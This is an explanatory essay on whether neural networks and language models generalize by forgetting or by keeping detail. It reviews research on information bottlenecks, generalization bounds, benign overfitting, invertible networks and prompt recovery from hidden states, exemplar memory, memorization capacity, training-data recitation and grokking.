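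The experiments are evidence against the claim that ordinary networks generalize because they go through a compression phase, but they don't refute the information bottleneck as a method. Engineers can build noise into a network and train it to compress, and Saxe and colleagues thought this might produce useful training techniques.

### Compression in large language models

The networks in this dispute were tiny by current standards. In *Learning is Forgetting*, Conklin, Hosking and colleagues (2026) applied the theory to large language models. They argue that pretraining is lossy compression, like saving a recording as an MP3 file, which drops sounds that listeners would hardly hear.

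Putting every neuron's output into bins would take far too much memory in a model of this size, so Conklin and colleagues used the *soft-entropy estimator*. It treats the activations that a layer produces for one token as a vector with thousands of dimensions, and scales every vector to the same length so that only direction matters. It then compares each vector with 100 random reference directions and divides a total weight of 1 among them, giving more to closer directions. Finally, it averages these weights over all the tokens in a sample and calculates the entropy of the average, which measures how widely the layer's vectors spread.

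To measure how much information the arrows carry about the input, Conklin and colleagues repeat the calculation separately for each token, such as every occurrence of "the". If all the arrows for "the" point in similar directions, while arrows in general point in many, an arrow's direction is strongly informative about which token the model has read. The average reduction in entropy is the estimate of I(X;Z). They estimate I(Y;Z) in the same way from the text that follows, then average the results over all layers and express them on a scale where 1 is the greatest possible entropy. They used a sample of 10,000 texts from C4, a large collection of web pages.

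The researchers tracked OLMo 2, a family of open models whose developers have published snapshots from throughout pretraining. In the 7-billion-parameter version, information about both the preceding and the following text first increased. Then information about the current token slowly declined, while information about the following text did not. The decline began about when the model's prediction error started to level off, as the two-phase theory predicts. The 32-billion version followed a similar course. The 1-billion version completed the first phase but then fluctuated and moved slowly away from the theoretical optimum. SmolLM2, another model with under 2 billion parameters, didn't come close to the optimum either.

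Conklin and colleagues conclude that models with fewer than 7 billion parameters struggle to compress late in training, but their results for a third family, Pythia, complicate this. The Pythia model with 1.4 billion parameters compressed, while the one with 6.9 billion was still gaining information about its input late in training. Both were trained on about 300 billion tokens, compared with 4 trillion for the smallest OLMo 2 model. Conklin and colleagues suggest that the smaller Pythia model had less to compress and that the larger one was undertrained. If so, the amount of training data matters as well as model size.

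They also compared 47 finished models on six benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and instruction following. For each model, they divided the information about the following text, I(Y;Z), by the information about the input, I(X;Z), and called the ratio "optimality". The rank correlation between optimality and the models' average scores was 0.52, where 1 would mean that both put the models in the same order. Models with less information about the input also tended to score higher, but this correlation was weaker, at −0.38. Information about the following text alone did not correlate significantly with the scores.

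The highest correlation, 0.76, was with *preference information*. Conklin and colleagues used pairs of answers to the same prompt, in which human raters or another judge had marked one answer as better. They estimated how much information a model's activations contain about whether an answer was preferred or rejected. Models that distinguished the two more clearly tended to have higher scores.

This result concerns information that models keep, so it doesn't support the claim that they do well because they discard information. Conklin and colleagues note that the preferred answers in their data are often the more correct or relevant ones. That may explain the result, because a model whose activations separate good answers from bad ones would naturally do well on tests of knowledge and reasoning. Preference information also predicted instruction following, with a correlation of 0.39, while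 optimality did not predict it at all. Since the 47 models differ in age, size and training data, these correlations don't establish what caused the high scores.

The overall pattern is fairly robust, since it held when Conklin and colleagues halved the number of reference directions and when they used other collections of text. But the method ignores the length of each arrow, and a hundred reference directions can describe a space with thousands of dimensions only coarsely. Two activations that point in slightly different directions receive nearly the same shares, even if a later layer could respond to them differently. Like the older bins, the estimator is therefore better at detecting clustering than at showing whether the model has discarded a detail.

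Another limitation is that the method covers only short contexts. The models read up to 512 tokens at a time, but Conklin and colleagues could calculate the information for no more than four, because most longer sequences occur only once in any sample. A fall in information about the current token could mean that the model is losing the token's identity, or that it is representing the token differently in each context, so that the vectors for "the" no longer point the same way. The better models had proportionally less information about single tokens and more about the words just before them, which fits the second explanation. The measured information about three and four tokens also fell during training, but the model could have been adding information about earlier tokens, which the method doesn't measure.

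"Optimal" is also a strong word for the result. The true bottleneck limit for a language model is not feasible to calculate, so Conklin and colleagues instead use a straight line on which a representation holds as much information about the following text as about the preceding text. No representation can cross that line if X is the whole preceding text. If X is only the last few tokens, a representation can cross it by drawing on earlier tokens. Some of the estimates for four tokens did cross the line, which Conklin and colleagues attribute to sparse data.

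The study measures how a model's activations relate to a sample of text while the model processes it. Despite its title, the study doesn't measure what models forget about their training examples or how much their weights have stored.

### How much the weights may remember

For the weights, there is a theorem. Let S be a training set of n examples and W the weights that a learning procedure produces from it. The *generalization gap* is the average error on new cases minus the average error on the training examples. Xu and Raginsky (2017), in *Information-theoretic analysis of generalization capability of learning algorithms*, proved that the size of the expected gap obeys

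gap ≤ √(2σ²I(W;S)/n)

I(W;S) measures how much information the weights contain about the training set, in *nats* (one nat is about 1.44 bits). The number σ limits how much the error can vary from one example to the next. For an error measure that runs from 0 to 1, σ is 1/2.

If the weights did not depend on the training set, the training examples would be as fair a test as new ones, and the gap would average zero. Training error is too low only because the learner chose its weights using those same examples. The theorem limits how much too low it can be, based on how much information the weights contain about the training set. It also gives a reason to expect that weight decay or added noise can help if they reduce this information.

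Suppose there are 10,000 training examples and the weights hold 200 nats of information about them. The bound is then √(2 × 0.25 × 200/10,000) = 0.1, so a network that makes no errors in training should have an error rate of at most 10 percent, on average, on new cases. With 20,000 nats the bound is 1, which is uninformative because the gap can't exceed 1 when error is measured from 0 to 1. Yet 20,000 nats is not much memory, at less than 3 bits per example.

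The theorem shows that a small memory is sufficient for a small gap, but not that it is necessary. Someone could take a network that has learned a good rule from little information and append a full copy of the training set to its weights, in a place the network never reads. I(W;S) would jump to its maximum and the bound would become useless, but every prediction would stay the same. *Fast Rate Information-theoretic Bounds on Generalization Errors* (2023) points out that I(W;S) can even be infinite when the learning procedure is deterministic, although a version of the bound that treats each example separately may still be informative.

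A network can also have a small gap and still perform badly. One that gives the same answer to every input has no gap because it has learned nothing from its examples, and it does equally badly on old and new cases. For this reason, Xu and Raginsky describe learning as a trade-off. A learner has to take in enough information to fit the data, but each additional nat loosens the guarantee.

### Networks that can memorize anything

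An older approach in learning theory looks at what a network could memorize instead of what it has memorized. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) explains the reasoning. A learning procedure chooses from a class of possible models. If the class is flexible enough to contain a model that fits any given set of labels, a perfect fit is no sign that the learner has found a real pattern, whereas a good fit from a limited class is unlikely to be luck. Theorems make this exact and support the traditional advice to prefer simple classes of models. But they guarantee nothing about modern networks, whose class of possible models is far too large.

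In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), Zhang, Bengio and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes such as airplanes, cats and ships. Then they replaced all the labels with random ones and trained the same networks again. One network, with about 1.65 million weights, classified every training image correctly in both cases. On new images it scored 85.75 percent after training on the true labels and 9.78 percent after training on the random ones, which is no better than guessing.

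Random labels have no pattern to find, so the network must have memorized them. Other networks did the same, and some fitted images of random pixels. On ImageNet, which has more than a million images in a thousand classes, a network learned 95 percent of the random labels. This took only a few times as long as learning the true ones.

To fit random labels in ten classes, a network must memorize at least 2.3 nats per image. Putting that figure into Xu and Raginsky's formula gives a bound of about 1.07 on the gap between training and test error. The bound is correctly uninformative here, since the gap cannot exceed 1, and the actual gap was 0.90. Their bound can distinguish true labels from random ones because it uses I(W;S), the mutual information between the learned weights and the training set, which depends on the data. A bound that depends only on the class of models gives the same value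 for both, because the network is the same.

The experiment shows that a system able to memorize everything can still learn the pattern. Regularization can't explain this, since the network that scored 85.75 percent had none. Adding weight decay raised its score only to 86.03 percent, and also training on randomly cropped images raised it to 89.05. Zhang and colleagues concluded that such measures often help but are "neither necessary nor by itself sufficient" for generalization.

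But the result doesn't show how much the network memorized when the labels were true. It may have fitted most of the images by learning real patterns. More direct evidence comes from runs in which only some of the labels were random. The networks fitted every label, including the wrong ones, and still classified new images better than chance, so they had both learned the pattern and memorized the noise. They made more errors on new images as the share of random labels grew, perhaps partly because fewer correct labels were left to learn from.

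*Memorization vs. generalization in deep learning* describes one plausible reason why a network that could memorize all its training examples learns patterns at all. When a thousand examples share a pattern, they all push the weights in the same direction, so the network learns the pattern faster than an accidental detail that appears in only one example. Other researchers have found that networks with random weights are much more likely to compute simple functions than complicated ones.

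Sterkenburg and colleagues object that such answers often end by claiming that training favors simple models and that simple models generalize. The classical theorems are about simple classes of models. No theorem shows that an individual model generalizes because it is simple, for instance because its weights are small. In their view, these answers appeal to simplicity where earlier explanations gave a proof. The explanation could still be right, but a preference for simple models helps only if the real pattern is simple in the same sense.

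### When fitting noise does no harm

In *benign overfitting*, a model fits its training data perfectly, errors included, and still predicts new cases almost as well as possible. *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression* (Bartlett, Long and colleagues, 2019) works out when this can happen in a simple model that predicts a number by multiplying each input by a weight and adding up the results. If there are more weights than examples, many choices of weights fit the data exactly. The paper studies the choice with the smallest sum of squared weights, which is the one ordinary training reaches when all the weights start at zero.

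Suppose a learner has to predict house prices that depend mainly on floor area, and the data also list thousands of trivial details about each house. Every sale price includes some random variation, caused for example by a buyer in a hurry. The learner can fit every training price exactly by giving floor area roughly its proper weight and spreading the random variation thinly over the trivial details. A new house has a different combination of these details, so their contributions mostly cancel out. With only a few trivial details, the weights on them would have to be large, which would make predictions for new houses inaccurate.

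Bartlett and colleagues proved that benign overfitting in this setting requires many more unimportant directions, like the trivial details, than examples. This helps explain why noisy examples did so much harm to the student network in Sun and colleagues' model of memory. The network had only as many weights as examples, so it had no spare directions to absorb the noise. Saxe and colleagues likewise report that overfitting in linear networks is worst when the number of inputs equals the number of examples, and lessens when there are more or fewer examples. In such cases, more capacity can make memorization less harmful.

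But the conditions are demanding. Bartlett and colleagues found that there must be many spare directions and that the variation in the data must be spread over them in the right way. *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions* (2026) extends the theory to other ways of choosing among perfect fits, and finds that the same method can behave very differently depending on whether the data follow a bell curve. These theorems show that fitting noise can be harmless in linear prediction, but large language models are far from linear, so the theorems do not establish that it is harmless in a chatbot.

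Errors caused by memorization may be confined to cases that resemble the memorized ones. According to *Memorization vs. generalization in deep learning*, harmful overfitting distorts a model's predictions everywhere, while benign overfitting distorts them only near particular examples. For example, when researchers changed a famous brainteaser so that the answer became obvious, language models often gave the answer to the original puzzle. Memorization caused this failure to generalize, but the failure need not affect problems that don't resemble a famous one. How much harm memorization does therefore depends partly on how often new cases look like a memorized example but need a different answer.

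## Systems that generalize while keeping every detail

Engineers can test whether a network needs to discard detail by building one that can't. Jacobsen, Smeulders and Oyallon (2018) built one for image recognition, called i-RevNet. It sorts photographs into a thousand classes, and anyone who has its weights can run it backwards from the last of its convolutional layers, which detect small patterns across the image, to recover the photograph.

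### A network that runs backwards

Networks use many operations that nobody can undo from the result alone. Squaring, for example, turns both 5 and −5 into 25. The i-RevNet contains operations like this but always keeps what it needs to reverse them. Each block of layers receives its input in two halves, a and b, and computes

new a = b

new b = a + F(b)

where F is a small stack of ordinary layers. Suppose a is 3, b is 5 and F squares its input. The block's output is then 5 and 28. To go backwards, one reads off b = 5, calculates F(b) = 25 again, and subtracts it from 28 to get a = 3. Nobody ever has to reverse F itself.

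Image networks usually shrink the picture as they process it, for instance by keeping only the largest of four neighbouring values. The i-RevNet instead stacks all four values at one position, so the picture has fewer positions but more values at each. Information is lost only after the last convolutional layer, where the network averages over positions and computes a score for each class.

Jacobsen and colleagues trained two versions on ImageNet and compared them with a ResNet, a standard image network, and a RevNet, an earlier design that is only partly reversible.

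| Network | Input recoverable | Parameters | Error on new images |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | no | 26 million | 24.7% |
| RevNet | no | 28 million | 25.2% |
| i-RevNet, large | yes | 181 million | 24.7% |
| i-RevNet, small | yes | 29 million | 26.7% |

The large version did as well as the ResNet but had about seven times as many parameters. The small version, at about the ResNet's size, made errors on 2 percent more of the images, though Jacobsen and colleagues had done little tuning and expected to narrow the gap. When they ran the small version backwards on ImageNet's validation images, it recovered them with a relative error of about three parts in a million, close to the computer's rounding error. A network can therefore generalize well on a hard task without discarding anything before its final step, but in this experiment the networks that kept everything were either larger or less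 accurate than the ResNet.

The i-RevNet generalizes by making irrelevant differences small. Each image consists of about 150,000 numbers, so it can be altered slightly in that many independent ways. For a typical photograph, 1,000 of these alterations accounted for 80 percent of the total effect on the final representation. Most of the others had very little effect, but all had some, which is why the photograph was recoverable. In the terms of the three-bit example, the network mostly ignores these details but discards none of them. This result concerns only the activations. It doesn't show that the weights don't need regularization, because the training included weight decay and randomly cropped, flipped and recoloured images.

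### Recovering a prompt from a language model

In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved that, under certain conditions, two different prompts never produce the same final hidden state. This holds even though nobody designed language models to be reversible, and many of their individual steps merge different inputs. A *hidden state* is the list of numbers a layer computes at one token. In a decoder-only model, the usual design for chatbots, it depends on that token and the ones before it. The model predicts the next token from the hidden state at the last position.

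The proof takes two different prompts and treats the squared distance between their final hidden states as a function of the model's weights. This function is *real-analytic*, which is a strong kind of smoothness, because the operations inside the model are. A real-analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume, like a curve drawn on a sheet of paper. The distance isn't zero everywhere, because one can choose weights that separate the two prompts, for example by making the model copy the first token at which they differ. If the starting weights are random, the probability that both prompts produce the same final hidden state is therefore zero. The same is true of all pairs of prompts up to a given length at once, because there are only finitely many. Training doesn't change this, because a step of gradient descent can stretch and bend a region of possible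 weights but can't flatten it into a set with no volume.

The proof requires random starting weights, a finite number of ordinary training steps, and smooth activation functions, which rules out ReLU. It fails if someone deliberately gives two tokens identical starting vectors or rounds the activations. The result also holds for an untrained network, so it can't explain why language models generalize. It shows only that they can do so without merging any two prompts.

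Nikolaou and colleagues then looked for collisions in real models, including GPT-2, Gemma 3 and Llama 3.1. They compared the final hidden states of 100,000 prompts, about five billion pairs, and found no collisions. They also took the ten prompts with the closest hidden states and extended each with every token in the vocabulary. They found no collisions among the resulting 343 billion pairs per model.

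They also wrote a program, SipIt, that recovers a prompt from its hidden states. It starts with the first position and tries tokens until one reproduces the hidden state there, using the mismatch from each attempt to choose the next token to try. It keeps the matching token and repeats the process at the next position. In a test on GPT-2, SipIt recovered all 100 twenty-token prompts exactly, in 28 seconds each on average. Trying tokens in random order took more than an hour.

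*Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (Słowikowski and Majewski, July 2026) studied how hard it is in practice to recover a prompt from a model's hidden state. The method searches for a starting vector that reproduces the hidden state, even if it doesn't belong to a real token, and then looks for real tokens nearby. With ten-token prompts and the smallest GPT-2 model, it recovered 66.9 percent of prompts exactly. Doubling the number of search steps and testing up to 10,000 nearby tokens instead of 2,000 raised this to 97.5 percent.

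Most errors involved very common words, such as "the", "and" and "of", which have similar starting vectors, so a slightly inaccurate search ends nearest to the wrong one. The method recovered names, numbers and technical terms almost perfectly. The information was present even when the search failed, since a wrong token produced a visibly different hidden state, which allowed the method to detect its own mistakes. SipIt was 47 times faster than the more accurate version of the new method and recovered all of the same 100 prompts, so the differences in success reflect the search method rather than what the model had kept.

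Both programs had the model's weights and the hidden states at every position, so they had to recover only one more token from each state. Recovering a whole prompt from the last hidden state alone is much harder. The proof implies that it is possible in principle, but Nikolaou and colleagues left designing an efficient method to future work.

### Present but too faint to use

These results can still be consistent with Conklin and colleagues' finding that language models compress their input. That finding relied on a coarse measure, and a network can keep detail in what Goldfeld and colleagues call "arbitrarily fine variations" of its activations.

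Von Strauss (2025), in *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, tested how fine these variations are by rounding hidden states. With 8 bits per number (256 possible values), no two sampled prompts collided in any model. With 4 bits (16 possible values), 1,713 pairs collided in one version of Llama 3.1, mostly in the later layers. Nikolaou and colleagues had found no collisions in 4-bit models, but they had rounded the weights, so the activations could still take many more values. Von Strauss also proved that rounding can't merge two hidden states if it moves each by less than half the distance between them.

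The proof of injectivity treats activations as numbers with unlimited digits, whereas a computer stores a fixed number of bits. The final hidden state in this Llama model has 4,096 numbers. At 16 bits each, they can hold 65,536 bits. A token from its vocabulary of about 128,000 takes about 17 bits, so there are more possible prompts of 3,900 tokens than possible final hidden states, and some of these prompts must produce the same state. Almost all prompts of that length are gibberish, so this doesn't mean that any two meaningful texts do.

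Differences can also become too small for a model to use. In *Transformers need glasses! Information over-squashing in language tasks*, Barbero, Banino and colleagues (2024) studied two prompts that differ only by one extra repeat of the last token. They proved that if information about position fades with distance, the prompts' final hidden states converge as the prompts get longer. Once the difference is smaller than the computer's precision, the model has to give the same answer to both. In Gemma 7B, this nearly happened with a row of about 50 ones. Adding a comma after every third digit kept the hidden states apart.

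Barbero and colleagues gave Gemini 1.5 a row of ones ending in a zero and asked for the last digit. At about 300 digits, it began to answer "one". A hint that the digit might not be a one helped considerably, which suggests that the model still had access to the zero but gave it too little weight. Gemini 1.5 dates from 2024, so the length at which it failed is a poor guide to how current models would do.

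Whether a detail counts as discarded therefore depends on how precisely something reads the activations. The injectivity results refute the claim that a language model has to erase its input to generalize, but they are compatible with a weaker form of the compression theory, in which training greatly shrinks differences that don't matter for prediction.

### Memories that vote

A system can keep every past example and still generalize. *Exemplar theories* in psychology hold that people do this by storing individual instances of a category and working out what they have in common only when needed. Consolidation theories hold instead that the brain gradually extracts the regularities into a separate store.

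The psychologist Douglas Hintzman developed an exemplar model called MINERVA 2 in the 1980s. In it, every experience leaves its own trace, which is a list of features. A cue activates all the traces at once, each in proportion to the cube of its similarity to the cue, and the sum of the activated traces comes to mind. Features that the traces share add up, while uncommon ones tend to cancel out. The sum therefore resembles a typical member of the category, even if the person has never encountered one.

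Hintzman used MINERVA 2, which stores no abstractions, to explain an experimental result that seemed to show that people do store them. People who learn to classify distorted versions of a dot pattern can also classify the original, which they haven't seen. Over the following days, their performance declines much less on the original than on the patterns they studied, as if the details fade and leave an abstraction behind. MINERVA 2 produces the same result when its traces lose features at random. Classifying a studied pattern suffers more because it depends heavily on that pattern's own trace, while classifying the original draws on many traces.

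Robert Nosofsky's *generalized context model*, published in 1986, makes the calculation explicit. The similarity between a new item x and a stored item y is

s(x,y) = exp(−Σ wₖ|xₖ − yₖ|)

where k runs over the features and wₖ is the attention that feature k receives. Every stored item then votes for its own category with a strength equal to its similarity to the new item. A category's share of the total vote is the probability that a person will choose it.

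In the sorting task from earlier, suppose a learner has stored four inputs, including 011 with the wrong label. It pays more attention to the first bit than to the others, so a mismatch there multiplies the similarity by 0.1, while a mismatch in either of the other bits multiplies it by 0.5.

| Stored item | Its pile | Similarity to 001 | Similarity to 111 | Similarity to 011 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
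| 000 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.025 | 0.25 |
| 010 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.5 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.025 |
| 011 | 1 (wrong) | 0.5 | 0.1 | 1 |
| **Share of vote for pile 1** | | **42%** | **82%** | **58%** |

The majority puts the new inputs 001 and 111 in the correct pile and gives 011 the wrong label stored with it. The learner has kept every example, including the mislabeled one, and generalizes correctly without storing the rule "go by the first bit".

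The result depends on the attention weights. If a mismatch in any bit multiplied the similarity by 0.5, the vote on 001 would be a tie. Some process must therefore still determine which differences matter, and much of the abstraction happens in that step. But the weights only change how much each feature counts, so the learner discards no stored detail. The drawback is that it has to compare each new item with everything it has stored.

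Engineers have built language models on the same principle. In 2019, Urvashi Khandelwal and colleagues ran a trained model over its training text again and stored every hidden state together with the token that came next. For new text, their program looked up the most similar stored states, used the tokens stored with them to predict the next token, and combined this prediction with the model's own. This *nearest-neighbour language model* predicted new text considerably better than the original, with no further training. For comparison, they trained another network without its usual regularization until it had memorized the training text in its weights. Combining that network's predictions with the original model's hardly helped. Storing every example was useful because the program measured similarity using the hidden states of a model that had already learned to generalize.

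### Correct answers beneath memorized mistakes

Ordinary language models have no separate list of examples, so their weights must hold both the general pattern and any exceptions. In *Reason to Rote*, Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) examined how models do this by training small four-layer models on 40,000 additions of four-digit numbers, 5 percent of which had wrong answers. For instance, 3012 + 2473 was paired with 7143 instead of 5485. Every digit in a wrong answer differed from the digit in the same position in the correct answer, so a model could produce the wrong answer only by memorizing it.

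The models first learned to add. After about 4,000 training steps, they gave the correct answer to nearly all the mislabelled sums, although the training data contained only wrong answers to them. At about step 5,000, they began switching to the wrong answers. By the end of training, they reproduced almost all the wrong answers and still added new numbers almost perfectly.

Du and colleagues then examined the trained models with the *logit lens*, which applies a model's final output step to an earlier layer to see what the model would answer at that point. They checked only the first digit of each answer. One layer before the end, the lens gave the correct digit for about half of the mislabelled sums and the memorized digit for about a tenth, roughly the rate expected from guessing. In the last layer, it gave the memorized digit almost every time. The models had evidently started to add the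 numbers before the last layer replaced the result with the memorized one.

A second task showed that reproducing a memorized answer can depend on the reasoning. The models answered questions such as "Who is the crush of the mentor of Adam?", which required them to identify Adam's mentor, Drew, before finding Drew's crush. Du and colleagues removed the information about the intermediate person, such as Drew, from the models' activations. This reduced correct answers to new questions, but it also made the models worse at reproducing memorized wrong answers, for which they didn't strictly need that information.

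Individual neurons in the addition models show how a model can memorize an exception and still keep the rule. One neuron responded strongly to sums in certain ranges, and this pattern stayed much the same, though noisier, after the model memorized the wrong labels. But its activation for 3536 + 4028, which had a wrong label, fell from 2.07 to 0.18. When the researchers restored activations like these to their values from before memorization, the model lost most of its memorized answers but still added new numbers correctly. The model is similar to the learner in the first section that kept its rule and recorded 011 as an exception.

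These models were very small and had few errors to memorize, and Du and colleagues expect generalization to collapse if the share of errors becomes large enough. They also note that generalization doesn't always come before memorization.

### Word classes before single words

Researchers who study how children learn language disagree about a similar question of order. Some think children form general categories early and then use them to learn particular words. Young children can understand a new verb from the structure of the sentence around it, and they make errors like "you can't happy me", which they are unlikely to have copied from adults. Others think children first store the phrases they hear and gradually generalize from them. They note that young children often use a verb only with the nouns and in the structures they have heard with it. Some researchers have suggested that language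 models support the second view, because models with so many parameters could store examples.

Jian and Manning (2026), in *Humans and transformer LMs*, tested this with 450 snapshots of a small GPT-2 model taken during pretraining. They used four classes of verbs. Verbs like "give" and verbs like "go" can both come before "to the", but a recipient follows with "give" and a place with "go". Verbs like "speak" and verbs like "spray" can both come before "with the". At each snapshot, they compared the model's predictions for the next word after different verbs. If the model learned classes first, its predictions for "give" should diverge from those for "go" before they diverge from those for "sell", which is in the same class as "give". If it learned single verbs first, the predictions for "give" and "sell" should diverge early, and the classes should emerge later.

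Differences between verb classes never appeared later than differences between verbs in the same class. "Give" verbs separated from "go" verbs about 50 training steps before verbs within either class began to differ. For the "speak" and "spray" classes, both kinds of difference appeared at the same time. Verbs in the same class then continued to grow apart until the end of training. In two further tests, on verbs that need an object and on relative clauses, general behaviour again appeared as soon as the model's predictions changed at all. For comparison, Jian and Manning built a simple system that only counted which words occurred near each verb. In that system, the "give" verbs grew apart individually before the class became distinct.

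The study's conclusion that abstraction drives language learning is stronger than its evidence, since the class came first in only one of the two comparisons between verb classes. The count-based system also represents exemplar theories poorly, because it keeps separate totals for each verb. In MINERVA 2, a memory of "sell" would contribute to predictions about "give" from the start. A model that stored instances and compared them in this way might also show the classes early. Jian and Manning measured only predictions, so they can't tell whether the model stored a class or computed it from stored instances.

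The order of learning counts against the idea that these models abstract by forgetting. GPT-2 distinguished giving from going before its predictions showed any difference between "give" and "sell", and the addition models could add before they memorized the wrong answers. In both cases the model learned the general pattern before the particulars, so it can't have arrived at the pattern by forgetting them.

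## How much language models store and when they begin to generalize

Language models could still depend on forgetting in another way. A model without enough room to store its examples one by one may have to learn what they have in common, as Karpathy thinks people do. If that is why models generalize, they should begin to do so when their storage fills up. To test this, researchers have to measure how much a model has stored about particular examples, excluding the general patterns it has learned.

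### Separating memorization from generalization

A model can produce a training text without having memorized it. If the text says that 2¹⁰⁰ is 1267650600228229401496703205376, a model that is good at arithmetic may give the same number without ever having seen it. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, therefore measured memorization by compression. A program can encode a text in about −log₂ p bits if a model gives that text the probability p, so better prediction means a shorter code. They compared the trained model with a reference model, which stands for general knowledge of the language. The number of bits that a model has memorized about a text is

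log₂ max(p, q) − log₂ q

where p is the probability that the trained model gives the text and q is the probability that the reference model gives it. Suppose the code for a passage is 200 bits long with the reference model and 150 bits long with the trained model. The trained model has then memorized 50 bits. If its code were 210 bits long, it would have memorized nothing, because general knowledge alone predicts the passage better. The result depends on the choice of reference, since any general pattern that the reference model has missed counts as memorization.

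Morris and colleagues measured how much language models can store by training small ones on data with no patterns. Each sequence had 64 tokens drawn at random from a vocabulary of 2,048, so it contained 704 bits of information. The models memorized small datasets completely, but as the datasets grew, the total number of memorized bits levelled off. A model with 6.86 million parameters stopped at about 25 million bits, or about 36,000 sequences. Across model sizes, the limit was about 3.6 bits per parameter. Training with 32-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones raised this limit only from 3.51 to 3.83, so most of the added precision stored no data. These figures are lower bounds, because training may not find the most efficient way to store the data.

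### A 13-billion-parameter model and its training text

At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with 13 billion parameters can hold 46.8 billion bits, or about 5.9 gigabytes. The OLMo 2 family includes a model of this size. According to *OLMo mix 1124*, published by OLMo's developer, Ai2, the family's pretraining mix contains 3.9 trillion tokens, or 22.4 terabytes of uncompressed text. That is about 3,800 times as much as the model could hold.

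The comparison exaggerates the gap, because much of any text is predictable. Suppose a model with good general knowledge needs an average of 3 bits per token to encode text. The mix would then contain 11.7 trillion bits that the model could not predict from general knowledge, still 250 times its capacity. If the model used all its capacity to store typical passages word for word, it could keep about 0.4 percent of the mix.

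Morris and colleagues measured capacity in models with at most 20 million parameters, so applying their figure to 13 billion is a large extrapolation. But even if their figure doesn't hold at that scale, a model of this size can't remember everything it was trained on. Thirteen billion weights of 16 bits each take up 26 gigabytes, and even if every bit stored text, the weights would hold less than a fiftieth of those 11.7 trillion bits.

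Which texts a language model memorizes depends partly on how unusual they are. Morris and colleagues removed duplicates from a collection of mostly English web text and trained a 20-million-parameter model on more of it than the model could memorize. The texts with the rarest words were typically the most memorized, and 17 of the 20 most memorized texts contained other languages, such as Japanese, Chinese or Hebrew. The model could reproduce one Japanese sequence in full when given only its first token.

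### What models can recite

Researchers can also test a model's memory directly by asking it to continue a text from its training data. In *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026) gave three models the first 50 tokens of documents from their training data. The models had 7 to 32 billion parameters, and all their training data was public, so the researchers could search it for every output. The longest word-for-word match between each continuation and the training data was 25 to 32 tokens on average. Only 0.14 to 0.52 percent of the continuations were at least 50 tokens long and occurred in full in a training document.

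Some models can recite far longer texts. *Extracting books from production language models* (January 2026) reports recovering two entire copyrighted novels almost word for word from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model released in early 2025. Recall varies widely between books and models. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) found that larger versions of Llama 2 recalled more, and recalled much more of *The Great Gatsby* than of *Orlando*.

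*Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) cites estimates that models have memorized between 0.1 and 10 percent of all sequences in their training data, depending on the model and the method. A figure above 0.4 percent need not contradict the capacity estimate, because models are more likely to memorize passages that occur many times in the data, and they need to store each of these only once. Predictable passages also take fewer bits to store.

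Language models reproduce much less of their training data in normal use than when prompted with the openings of training documents. When Barmina and colleagues used ordinary sentences as prompts instead, near-verbatim overlap with the training data was 4 to 57 times lower. With no prompt, the models often reproduced as much as they did with the document openings, but most of it was duplicated licences, code and templates.

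Recitation is still an imperfect measure of memorization. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) shows that capable models, when told to repeat a text, copy unseen texts about as well as training texts. It therefore counts a recited passage as memorized only if the model gives it a higher probability than it gives comparable text from outside the training data. When Morris and colleagues trained small models on enough deduplicated text, the models completed training passages no more often than new ones, so their correct completions came from generalization. Recitation can also miss memorization. In some of their experiments, Morris and colleagues could identify with high accuracy which texts a model had trained on, even though it couldn't recite any of them.

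### Grokking

A network large enough to memorize its training data may do so and still generalize much later. In 2022, Alethea Power and colleagues described this delay, called *grokking*, in small networks trained on arithmetic puzzles. A common puzzle is division modulo a prime number p, which uses only the whole numbers from 0 to p − 1 and replaces each product with its remainder after division by p. With p = 7, 3 divided by 2 is 5, because 2 × 5 = 10, which leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7. The network trains on some of the possible problems and soon answers all of them correctly while failing on the rest. After much more training on the same problems, it learns to solve the others too.

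In 2023 Vikrant Varma and colleagues explained the delay as a competition between two circuits. One memorizes answers and forms quickly, while the other computes them from a general rule and forms slowly. Both can answer the training problems correctly, but memorization needs additional weight for each new answer, while one rule covers every problem. Weight decay therefore favours the general circuit, which reduces the error more for the same total weight. The general circuit gradually takes over and the memorizing one shrinks.

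On this account the network does give up stored answers, but this does not show that abstraction requires forgetting, because the general circuit has to exist before it can replace those answers. Neel Nanda and colleagues found that in networks that learned modular addition, this circuit began to form before accuracy on new problems improved. Forgetting may stop the memorized answers from interfering, but it does not produce the general rule.

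### Memorization and generalization as a race

In *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, Song and Ye (2026) studied how this delay depends on a network's size. They trained two-layer networks of different sizes on modular division and measured a generalization time and a memorization time for each size. The generalization time is the number of passes through the training data a network needs to solve 99 percent of unseen problems. The memorization time is the number of passes it needs to learn 99 percent of an equally large set of random answers, which it can only memorize.

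They also estimated how large a network must be to memorize its training problems. For a prime p there are p(p − 1) division problems, and the network trains on half of them. Its vocabulary has p + 2 symbols, one for each number plus a division sign and an equals sign, so they count log₂(p + 2) bits for each answer. Memorizing the whole training set therefore takes

½ × p(p − 1) × log₂(p + 2)

bits. For p = 113, this is 6,328 answers at about 6.85 bits each, or about 43,300 bits. Song and Ye's networks could store about 0.785 bits per parameter, so a network would need about 55,000 parameters.

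Song and Ye's figure of 0.785 bits per parameter is much lower than the 3.6 that Morris and colleagues found. One reason may be that Song and Ye used strong weight decay and dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training. The number of bits per parameter evidently depends on a network's design and training, so neither figure applies to all models.

The smallest networks learned neither the training problems nor the new ones, medium-sized networks learned both together, and the largest memorized first and generalized later. Some medium-sized networks had more than enough capacity to memorize the training set but generalized without memorizing it first. At p = 113, a network with about 138,000 parameters, two and a half times the estimated minimum for memorization, generalized late in all ten runs. But Song and Ye count any delay as grokking, and the shortest delay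 was only two passes through the data.

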